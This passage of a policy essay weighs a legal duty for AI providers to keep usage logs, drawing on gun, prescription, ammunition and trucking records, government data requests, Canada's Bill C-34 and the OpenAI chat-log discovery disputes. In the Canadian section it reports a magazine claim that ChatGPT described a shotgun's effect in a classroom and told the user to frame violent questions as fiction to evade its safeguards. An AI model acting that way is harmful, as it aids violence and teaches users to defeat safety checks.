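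A legal duty to log would make regular practice easier to prove, because the company would record every request in the same way. Regular practice matters because courts distrust records that a business prepares for a particular dispute. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a railway's report of its driver's account of an accident because the railway had prepared it mainly for litigation. Criminal defendants could raise a related objection to a log that exists only because the state wants evidence, since the Sixth Amendment gives them the right to confront witnesses and the Court has treated some records created for trial as testimony. The objection should be weak for automatic entries, which have no human witness, and stronger for an employee's written conclusion that a user broke the law.

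The record also has to be authentic, meaning it is what the prosecutor claims it is. Since December 2017 the federal rules have allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing, so an engineer need not travel to every trial. In a typical case, an employee would export the account's entries, compute a hash of the exported file and sign a certificate describing the process. Before trial, an examiner would compute the hash of the prosecutor's copy. If the two hashes match, the copy has not changed since the export. The defence must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

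The hash check detects only changes made after the export. If the company altered the log a month earlier, both copies would contain the alteration and the hashes would still match. A hash chain with codes deposited outside the company would cover the earlier period too.

### Who was at the keyboard

Even an unaltered log identifies only an account. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors had Facebook chats from an account under a false name, with a certificate from Facebook. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the certificate could show that the accounts had exchanged messages at certain times, but not who had written them. It upheld the conviction because other evidence linked the defendant to the messages. Victims testified about their contact with the account, and the defendant turned up at meetings arranged in the chats.

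It is also hard to prove who wrote the prompts in an AI log, and a conversation with a chatbot has no human recipient who can testify. Prosecutors would need to find the session on the defendant's phone, show that he was alone with the computer, or point to details in the prompts that few other people would know. A long conversation could help because people mention their jobs, families and plans, but a single image request offers very little identifying information.

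Some providers are starting to check identities. From July 2026, Anthropic could ask some users for a government identity document and a photo or video of their face, according to ThePrint's *Claude maker Anthropic to ask some users for govt-issued IDs* (2026). This strengthens the link between a person and an account on the day of the check, but it doesn't show who used the account six months later. A gun buyer, by contrast, shows a card and signs the form for each purchase.

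### What governments ask AI companies for

AI companies already hand records to governments, though they have no general duty to keep them. OpenAI divides the requests it receives into three groups. Non-content requests are for details such as a user's name, email address and payments, content requests are for prompts, outputs and files, and emergency requests involve a danger of death or serious injury. The latest request counts come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and the earlier ones from its half-yearly reports.

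| Requests to OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total rose about 21-fold in two years. ChatGPT gained many users over that time, but probably not 21 times as many, so investigators seem to be learning that these records exist. The numbers are still far smaller than those for ATF's trace requests. The table omits US national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to publish only as a range, and that range was 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

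Anthropic has received far fewer requests. It reported none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, according to its report, it received 20 non-content requests and provided data in response to seven. It also received two content requests, and provided data in response to both, and seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts.

OpenAI's policy for US agencies requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, and at least a subpoena for other account data. Civil litigants use a separate process. A government request must state the period it covers and unambiguously identify the account. This is almost the reverse of a gun trace, in which officials know the gun and ask for the person. A detective with an anonymous fake photograph doesn't know the account and needs the log to identify it.

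The largest flow of AI records to the authorities comes from reports that providers must make without being asked. US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received, and Anthropic made 15,079. OpenAI says that its reports may identify the user and include the illegal content, and that one user or image can generate several reports. Since 2024 federal law has also required providers to preserve what they reported for a year, which creates a compulsory content log limited to material that a company has already identified as probably criminal.

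### Prosecutions that used chat records

The published counts don't show how many requests led to charges, but a few cases show how prosecutors use the conversations.

In October 2025 Forbes reported what appeared to be the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. A suspected administrator of child-abuse websites had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some of his prompts. The prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character, had nothing to do with the alleged crimes, but agents tried to trace a person from them by asking OpenAI who had written them. Agents had apparently already identified their suspect from personal details he gave in the undercover chats, so OpenAI's records could at most confirm the identification.

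The same month, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that later became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The complaint cited a picture of a burning forest that he had generated with ChatGPT months earlier, and a question he asked ChatGPT on the night of the fire about whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts one. He pleaded not guilty. The conversations may help show his state of mind, but they don't place him at the scene. Investigators used other evidence for that, including his phone's location. Many people generate pictures of disasters, so a jury could easily give the image too much weight.

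The conversations in *United States v. Heppner* took place after the alleged crime, when the defendant, a businessman accused of fraud, used Claude to prepare material for his defence. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the exchanges, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. FBI agents had found copies on devices they seized from him, so prosecutors did not need Anthropic's copy.

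Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in each, the chat record supplemented a case that investigators were building from other evidence. None depended on a law requiring the provider to keep the chat record.

### What a mandate would add

A mandate would help most when an investigator learns of a conversation after the provider would normally have deleted it. OpenAI warns agencies that it may not retain records unless they ask it to. On a valid request, it will preserve data for 90 days and extend that once for another 90. If an officer has a suspect and acts quickly, a preservation request already does much of what a compulsory content log would do. It cannot help with fakes discovered much later.

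Nobody can yet say how often this happens. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests. Its report doesn't separate requests that failed because records had been deleted from those that failed because of defective paperwork or nonexistent accounts. Only failures caused by deletion would support the case for longer retention.

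A mandate could also extend record-keeping to providers that keep few records and require all providers to record the same fields. That would make logs easier to certify and compare. A complete log could help an employer defend itself if it is accused of using a biased screening tool.

A logging duty would also create a new offence. Without the duty, a company that deletes its records on schedule has usually done nothing wrong, unless it knew that an investigation or lawsuit was likely. With it, the company could be penalised for the missing log itself, as Girls Gone Wild was for its missing files. Judging by that case and the gun forms, prosecutors and regulators might use such a law more against companies that kept bad logs than against people who misused the companies' systems.

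## Whether anyone reads the records, and whether harm falls

Punishing companies for bad logs makes sense only if good logs reduce harm, and that is hard to test. Governments usually introduce compulsory records alongside other rules, as they did with the cold-medicine log and purchase limits, so a later fall in crime could have several causes. The best evidence comes from prescription monitoring databases. Nearly every state built one, but only some required doctors to check it, so researchers can compare the effects of keeping a record with the effects of requiring doctors to check it.

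### Doctors who had to look

For years many doctors ignored the databases. Buchmueller and Carey (2017) report in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* that fewer than one in ten Florida physicians created a login in the first year. Two years after Rhode Island prescribers gained access, state officials estimated that they used the database for only about 10 per cent of prescriptions. Doctors complained about the paperwork and said a list of past prescriptions was hard to interpret. Some states then made the check compulsory. When New York did so in 2013, registered users increased fourteenfold and daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

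Buchmueller and Carey studied prescription claims from 2007 to 2013 in Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people. Over that period, 17 states set up their first database without requiring anyone to consult it. Ten states required prescribers to check the database in at least some circumstances. Nine of those ten already had one, so the main change there was the duty to check it. Buchmueller and Carey measured the change in each state after its law and subtracted the change over the same period in states whose law stayed the same. A national trend, such as growing worry about opioids, should affect both groups and cancel out.

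Prescription databases had no detectable effect where prescribers did not have to check them. Where checking was required, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8 per cent, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15 per cent. The share who made at least four new-patient visits within six months, a possible sign of searching for a willing doctor, fell by 15 per cent.

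Two further results make it more likely that the laws caused these changes. The use of statins and antidepressants, which patients rarely collect from many doctors, did not change. Excessive quantities also fell most in the five states that required a check for every patient in every setting. Three other states required a check only when the prescriber was already suspicious, which limits the value of a database meant to reveal problems a doctor does not suspect.

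It is less clear whether the checks prevented harm. Opioid poisonings among Medicare patients fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Some patients also avoided the checks. Residents of states that required them got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, whose databases were seldom linked.

*Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse*, a study of admissions for addiction treatment and deaths related to prescription drugs, found more encouraging results. It also found no substantial effect from just running a database, but it linked compulsory checks to less abuse, especially among people aged 18 to 24. Medicare covers few people of that age, which may explain part of the difference in results.

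Neither result shows whether fewer people died overall. When a doctor turns a patient away, the patient can buy heroin or illicit fentanyl, and prescription databases don't record those purchases. So deaths from prescribed drugs could fall while total overdose deaths rise. Total overdose deaths did rise for years after 2013 as fentanyl spread, but fentanyl reached states with and without compulsory checks, so the national trend cannot show how much the checks contributed.

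### Ammunition logs before and after police read them

Federal law once required dealers to record ammunition buyers as well as gun buyers. Congress ended most of the ammunition recordkeeping in 1986 with the support of ATF, which considered the records of little value to law enforcement. ATF's view is plausible if the records are meant for tracing, because a cartridge has no serial number and police cannot trace a spent case to its buyer as they can a pistol. But the records can also show that a particular customer was not allowed to buy ammunition.

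Los Angeles kept a local rule requiring dealers to record each ammunition buyer's name, address, identity-card number and thumbprint, and police collected the logs from time to time. Until 2004, officers consulted the logs only when investigating a specific crime, according to *Criminal Purchase of Firearm Ammunition* (2008), a summary from NIJ, the Justice Department's research arm. Nobody checked buyers' criminal records at the time of sale, because the federal background check covered guns but not ammunition.

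In *The criminal purchase of firearm ammunition*, Ridgeway, Tita and colleagues checked the buyers in two months of handwritten entries from 2004 against criminal records, which the police had not done. Of 2,540 purchases, 2.8 per cent, or about 71, were by people who could not legally own ammunition. Those buyers bought more than 10,000 rounds in total, and left their names and thumbprints in a book that the police were going to collect.

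NIJ concluded that the logs were not deterring many barred buyers, but the data cannot quite show that, because a barred buyer who stayed away would leave no entry. A few buyers came from the high-crime neighbourhoods in the south of the city, and the researchers suspected that others there were shopping just across the city boundary, where the rules differed. The study does show that the logs contained evidence of dozens of offences that nobody had looked for.

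Police then began to read the logs. Giffords, a gun-control group, reports that the Los Angeles ordinance led to 30 investigations, nine arrests and the seizure of 45 guns between 2004 and mid-2006. If the two months in the study were typical, barred buyers were making more than 400 purchases a year, so police probably followed up only a small share. Sacramento identified 156 barred buyers under its ordinance in less than a year in 2008, which led to 37 felony convictions and the seizure of 84 guns. These totals show that the logs became useful once police read them, but finding out whether the logs reduced shootings would require a comparison with similar cities that kept none.

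### Truck drivers who kept to their hours

Police can read a record promptly and still not prevent the harm it is meant to prevent. To reduce crashes caused by tiredness, US rules generally limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day. Drivers used to write their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. Officers can check the log at a roadside inspection and order a driver who is over the limit off the road.

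In 2015 the Department of Transportation estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used data from about four million roadside inspections and found that compliance with the driving limits rose a great deal. But the University of Arkansas article *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that crashes did not clearly fall and may have increased, because many drivers sped and took other risks to cover more miles in the time they had.

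The limit on a driver's working day makes that easy to believe. A driver who covers 660 miles in 11 hours averages 60 miles an hour. If a warehouse keeps her waiting for four hours, she has ten hours left in the 14-hour day and would need to average 66 to cover the same distance. With a paper log, she could have recorded a shorter wait and driven longer. Electronic logs removed that dangerous option, but many drivers are paid by the mile, so they still had a reason to make up the time, and speeding was the obvious way left to do it.

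The department told Congress that it could not confirm whether the devices were improving safety, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*, a trade-press report. Exemptions from the driving limits and a new database of drivers' drug tests had been introduced around the same time. Some of the records are also false. Makers certify their own devices, and in FreightWaves' *ELD loopholes fueling fraud, driving good carriers out of business, experts warn*, one trucking executive, who competes with fleets that manipulate their logs, says those fleets run up to 5,000 miles a week, twice what an honest fleet can manage. That would mean more than 80 hours a week at the wheel, well above the legal limit.

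### Reading a record in time

| Record | Who read it, and when | What changed | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription database, checking optional | A minority of prescribers | Nothing detectable | None detected |
| Prescription database, checking compulsory | Prescribers, before prescribing | Fewer patients with many prescribers | No clear change in Medicare poisonings; less abuse in another study |
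| Los Angeles ammunition log, before 2004 | Police, after a specific crime | Barred buyers went on buying | Not measured |
| Ammunition logs in Los Angeles and Sacramento, later | Police, after the sale | Arrests and seizures | Not measured |
| Truck drivers' electronic log | Roadside inspectors, during the working day | Drivers kept to their hours | Crashes did not clearly fall |

Records change behaviour when someone must consult them before making a decision. A doctor who checks a prescription database can still refuse to prescribe, whereas a detective who checks an ammunition log after a shooting can only look for the buyer. Compulsion matters too, because busy professionals often skip optional checks, even useful ones.

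Checking a record in time isn't enough if it measures the wrong thing. Truck logs measure driving hours, but speeding also causes deaths. Linked pharmacy logs let pharmacies check each sale in time, but they total only one person's purchases, so they miss smurfing, in which several people each buy a legal amount. A law requiring AI usage logs would need to settle who has to read an entry, what they could still decide when they read it, and whether the entry would contain what they needed to know.

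### The account OpenAI had already read

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that the company had banned it without telling the police.

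Van Dort's law-journal essay *Closing the Reporting Gap* recounts that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios of gun violence. Some urged the company to alert the Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. OpenAI's rule was to alert police only if there were signs of "credible and imminent planning", and managers decided that the messages did not meet that standard. Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through other accounts. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

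A duty to keep usage logs would have changed little here, since the record existed, software had flagged it and people had read it in time. Those people had to decide for themselves only whether to close the account. Company policy determined whether to involve the police, because neither Canadian nor US law required a report. US law allows a provider to disclose a conversation if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

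Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Police would have received violent scenarios with no stated date or target, eight months before the attack, and would have needed grounds to act. They might have learned about weapons in the home or talked to her family, or they might have visited, found no crime and left.

OpenAI's rule worked as intended in a Florida case. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in the car park of a sports centre and claimed to have bought guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI reviewed the messages and told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had identified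 a victim, a place and a deadline, which made the decision much easier than the one about Van Rootselaar.

After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules and would now report conversations like hers. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also did not say how many accounts its staff considered but did not refer, so outsiders cannot tell where the new threshold lies. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Staffing may matter as much as the threshold. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

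### Canada's response

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would place direct safety duties on chatbot operators. Under section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a chatbot would have to break off immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone else, and direct the user to a crisis service where a person was available at that moment. This resembles the compulsory check of a prescription database, because the chatbot would have to act while the conversation was still going on.

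The bill does not require operators to tell the police. Section 58 requires them to file a safety plan that describes their criteria, "if any", for notifying police about a risk of death or serious injury. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances, but the public version must omit the circumstances. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that this approach relies on publicity instead of a duty to act.

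The bill doesn't require chatbot operators to provide the number of accounts that staff reviewed and decided not to report, a group that included Van Rootselaar's. Regulations could add this requirement. The bill also doesn't require operators to preserve conversations from those accounts, whereas social media companies would have to keep violent or terrorist content for a year after taking it down and then destroy it.

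Some critics think the bill should go further. Giansante argues that AI companies should not set their own reporting thresholds, since banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report dangerous patients. Van Dort proposes a tipline modelled on the US system for child-abuse material, where experts would assess each threat before deciding whether to involve police. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general has asked for changes to the Criminal Code. That request followed a magazine report that ChatGPT had vividly described to Van Rootselaar how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to present violent questions as fiction to get past its safeguards.

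Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, caution against starting with reports to police, which they say would raise constitutional and privacy problems and distract from how companies design chatbots. The magazine's account, if accurate, supports their point about design, because a chatbot that refused to discuss attacking a classroom would do some good even if nobody ever read the log.

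Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, makes a different objection in the Epoch Times. He expects companies that face fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue to send the police harmless conversations to be safe. The bill does not require companies to notify the police, so they could not be fined simply for keeping quiet. His argument is stronger against the reporting duty that others want. He is right that software would have to examine every message to determine when to interrupt, but it could do that without storing any.

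The Safe Social Media Act was still in committee in early December 2026. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor who was among the witnesses, raised the many questions the bill leaves to later regulations. MediaPolicy.ca expected amendments in the new year, with the government's majority deciding which ones pass (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

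### A duty to report and a duty to log

| | Duty to log | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Stores an entry for every use | Sends selected cases to an outside body |
| Who has to judge the content | Nobody, until someone asks | The company, when it finds the content |
| What officials receive | Nothing, unless they request it | A case they did not ask for |
| Most likely failure | Nobody reads the entries | Too many reports, or the wrong ones |
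| Likely effect in the Tumbler Ridge case | Little, since OpenAI already had the record | A report in June 2025, if the legal threshold covered her messages |

US law requires reports of child sexual abuse material, and their number can be large. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. It made about 200 voluntary referrals in the third quarter, or about two a day.

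The legal duty explains only part of that gap. The material is illegal in itself, so a reviewer does not have to predict what the user will do next. Software can match many images to known ones, and a national centre receives the reports. A violent message, by contrast, is usually lawful, may be part of a novel, and matters mainly as a clue to what someone might do later.

A provider must report what it knows about as soon as reasonably possible, but it does not have to search. The number of reports therefore depends partly on how hard a company looks, and a company could legally report less by looking less. As with the ammunition logs, the reports are useful only if someone reads them, and the count does not show how many led police to a child in danger.

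### A million false alarms

A duty to report threats would face the base rate problem. When something is very rare among the people being checked, even an accurate test for it produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. Suppose also that software catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 dangerous users and 999,999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged account in 1,000 would belong to a dangerous person.

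Human review would help, and a large company could afford it. If each flagged account took ten minutes to read, about 100 full-time reviewers could read them all in a year. If they judged 95 per cent of cases correctly, they would pass on about 940 dangerous users and 50,000 harmless ones, so police would still be investigating more than 50 harmless people for each dangerous one. The harmless people would include novelists, teenagers showing off, and people in distress for whom a police visit could make things worse. OpenAI has raised a similar worry about officers turning up to question people who have broken no law.

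The false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate.

| Harmless users wrongly flagged | False flags | Dangerous users found | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 990 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |

Nobody knows the true numbers, and the example understates false alarms because it tests each user only once. If software tested every exchange, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 3 million false flags a day, at the 3 billion daily exchanges assumed earlier to estimate storage. But the example also treats all flags alike, whereas a reviewer could start with people who name a victim and a date, as the man in Florida did. Van Rootselaar's messages apparently named neither, so a threshold low enough to include her would also include many people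 who never hurt anyone.

The same test would work well on ammunition buyers. Among the 2,540 Los Angeles purchases, it would find about 70 of the 71 made by barred buyers and wrongly flag two or three others. About one purchase in 36 was illegal, compared with one dangerous user in a million in the chatbot example. Officials can also look up whether a buyer has a felony conviction, but they have no similar way to check whether a stranger's violent story is a plan.

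AI usage logs are therefore more likely to prevent harm if people consult them to answer a factual question about a small group. A rule could require providers to check whether they had previously banned a new account holder for violent content. That might have stopped Van Rootselaar from returning, but only if the provider could recognise her under new details. It could also require employers to read an automated screening tool's log before rejecting an applicant, while they could still correct a mistake. A rushed recruiter might click through the log without reading it, so inspectors would also need to check how often people changed a decision after looking.

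## What the records cost in privacy

Officials use only a few of a log's entries, but everyone recorded in it loses some privacy. A thief may steal the log, someone may use it for a purpose lawmakers never intended, and people may give up something lawful to avoid being recorded. All three have happened with the older records, and the first two have happened with AI conversations that companies kept for their own reasons.

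### Leaks

On 30 April 2009 a hacker broke into Virginia's prescription monitoring database and demanded $10 million. In the ransom note, quoted by PolitiFact, the hacker claimed to have 8,257,378 patient records and 35,548,087 prescriptions. The first number was larger than Virginia's population, so the database held duplicates or out-of-state patients, or the hacker was exaggerating. According to Graham Cluley's *530,000 Virginia patients individually warned of SSN hack*, each entry listed the patient's name, birth date and address, and the drug and amount prescribed.

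State officials could not tell what the hacker had taken, so as a precaution they wrote to about 530,000 people whose entries may have included a Social Security number, as SC Media's *Virginia notifies breach victims* reported. The blogger Dissent (2010) reported in *(update) Hacker remains at large year after cyberattack on Va. data* that the attack had disabled the agency's computers for weeks and that investigators still did not know who was responsible. Patients could have protected themselves only by leaving a prescription unfilled.

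More recently, in October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that an attacker had gained access to the systems of a company that handled its customer support, and that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their identity documents exposed. Many had sent the documents to appeal a decision that they were too young. Britain had begun enforcing online age checks that July, but its law doesn't require services to build up an archive of identity documents, and Discord's grew out of the appeals process.

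Officials can also leak records by mistake. In June 2022 California's justice department launched a public website of gun statistics that exposed the names, addresses and birth dates of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons.

AI conversations have leaked on a larger scale. Early in 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that a misconfigured database had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes people's questions to other companies' models. Some users had asked how to kill themselves. A security researcher found and reported the fault, and it is not clear whether anyone else had found it first. In August 2025 Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok in Google's search results. Pressing the "share" button had created a public web page for each conversation.

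A leak in November 2025 was much less revealing. Mixpanel, an analytics company, lost data about some of OpenAI's business customers, including names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or outputs. The data was enough to help a fraudster write a convincing email.

The law did not require any of these AI companies to keep the data, so the risk already exists without a logging duty. Chat & Ask AI was a small company's app running on large companies' models. A law that made every provider and deployer keep conversations would spread the risk to thousands of similar businesses, which would have to hold copies whether or not they could protect them.

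### Police searches of prescription records

Doctors and pharmacists are now the main users of prescription databases, but the police use them too. In 2013 a detective investigating the theft of morphine from ambulances near Salt Lake City looked up all 480 employees of the local fire service in Utah's database. He had no warrant, and state law did not then require one. Prosecutors charged two of the firefighters over their own prescriptions rather than the theft, and later dropped both cases.

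The other 478 employees had come under suspicion only because of where they worked. The two men sued, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the detective was immune because no court had clearly established that he needed a warrant. Utah now requires one.

Federal agents can get around state limits. Oregon required a court order before police could see its database, but the DEA demanded records with administrative subpoenas, which it issues without a judge's approval. Oregon sued, and several patients and a doctor joined the case. In 2014 a federal district judge held that patients reasonably expect their prescription records to stay private and that the DEA needed a warrant. The Ninth Circuit overturned the ruling in 2017 without deciding the privacy question. It held that federal subpoena law overrode Oregon's rule and that the patients had no standing to press their own claim.

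Courts that have reached the question disagree. Louisiana's Supreme Court held in 2009 that police need a warrant to obtain someone's medical and prescription records for a criminal investigation. The records in that case came from doctors and pharmacies rather than a state database. Federal appeals courts have since tended to side with the government. In 2022 the First Circuit enforced a DEA subpoena for a patient's entries in New Hampshire's database, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his opioid prescription records in Nevada's database.

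Both courts relied heavily on how closely the government already regulates these drugs. That reasoning is a little circular, because a person's claim to privacy weakens as the state records more and lets more people read the record. Conversations have no century-long history of tight control like that of opioids, so a court might well treat an AI usage log differently. But a law that opened such logs to routine inspection would start to give officials the same argument.

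### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

The largest unplanned use of AI conversations so far came from newspaper lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train ChatGPT, and other publishers filed similar cases. The publishers wanted the conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users, which is one of the disputed questions.

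In January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to order OpenAI to keep them all, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI replied that its users had chosen to delete those chats and that privacy laws around the world gave them the right to do so.

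By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would take such steps without an order, and the publishers had given Judge Wang reason to think the volume of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May 2025 she ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output data that it would otherwise delete, including data that users or privacy laws required it to erase (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang 2025). The two-page order has no end date. According to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, she declined a few days later to reconsider it, saying it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

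The order affected people who had no part in the lawsuit. Someone who deleted a conversation about a miscarriage in June 2025 could reasonably have expected it to be gone in July. TechRound reports that some users tried to intervene, but Wang refused to let them because they were not parties to the case. OpenAI told customers that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or businesses with a zero-retention contract, so the people who kept control of their data were mostly those whose employers had negotiated for it.

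On 9 October 2025 Wang approved a joint request to release OpenAI from the duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data linked to more than 90 website domains that the publishers had listed.

Whether OpenAI fully obeyed the order is disputed. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' request for sanctions, alleges that OpenAI kept deleting conversations afterwards, including more than a million that the publishers had selected as evidence. This is one side's account, but it quotes Wang describing compliance as an "ongoing issue" in February 2026. If the allegation is true, some users kept more privacy than the order would have left them.

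### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

The preserved conversations stayed with OpenAI, but the publishers also wanted to read them. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and in July they asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted for the time being. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

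In October OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself, handing over only those that were relevant to the publishers' work. In November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and in December she refused to reconsider.

In its appeal to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) made several objections:

- Removing names does not make a conversation private. The software was not designed to take out someone's medical details, finances or trading strategy if these did not identify the person directly.
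- Anonymous records can sometimes be traced. In 2006 AOL released the searches of 650,000 unnamed users, and two New York Times reporters worked out who one of them was.
- Almost none of the sample was about the publishers. By their own expert's estimate, between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations contained their material, which is 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.
- The Times had successfully resisted handing over its own staff's AI chats, on grounds that included the confidentiality of its reporting.

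OpenAI also relied on *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals court decision in an insider-trading case. The court stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls because many were personal, irrelevant to the case and made by innocent people. In an earlier letter quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI warned that anyone suing an AI company could now demand tens of millions of conversations without first narrowing them to the relevant ones.

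On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld both of Wang's rulings. He agreed that conversations unrelated to the news were also relevant, because OpenAI's fair-use defence depends partly on showing that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. He thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the cut from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting who could see the material. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody doubted that OpenAI had stored them lawfully. He also held that no precedent required the court to choose the least burdensome method.

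OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but OpenAI would have controlled the search, and the publishers could not have checked what the search missed. A neutral expert could have run it instead, which would have taken longer but addressed both problems.

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025 with about 19 billion redactions, close to a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in late January. Redacting enough to protect everyone had left too little to analyse. Any law meant to produce logs that are both anonymous and useful will face the same problem.

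On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs. They date from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In her short order, Wang said she would explain her decision more fully later. The publishers say that OpenAI had collected these logs and removed identifying details for its own testing. OpenAI had objected that the logs were unrepresentative, irrelevant and private. In May 2026 it said that the publishers had been able to inspect the main set, 78 million conversations, since April 2025, which seems hard to reconcile with its privacy objection.

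OpenAI states in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the production order and that access controls stop the publishers from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. The parties were still waiting for a fair use ruling in early November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

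### People who stay away

The drop in submissions to Dodson and Ross's educational website, described earlier, is one sign that compulsory identification puts people off. The trial court in the Section 2257 case found only two projects that the law had made practically impossible, the website and Barbara Alper's plan to photograph gay men having anonymous sex on Fire Island. Smith pointed out that the men could still be anonymous to one another, because only Alper would need to see their documents. But inspectors could read her files, and the men would have had to trust her to keep the files safe.

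Both projects depended on anonymity, so they offer little evidence about ordinary users. Broader evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic US intelligence agencies collected. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism and found that views fell by nearly 30 per cent afterwards. Reading an encyclopedia article about a dirty bomb is legal, and most of those readers were presumably students or people following the news. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the revelations and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

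Neither study can rule out that public interest in terrorism was fading anyway, although the drop Penney found was sudden. Both also measured the response to shocking news, whereas a routine log mentioned in a company's terms of use might deter fewer people because few would notice it.

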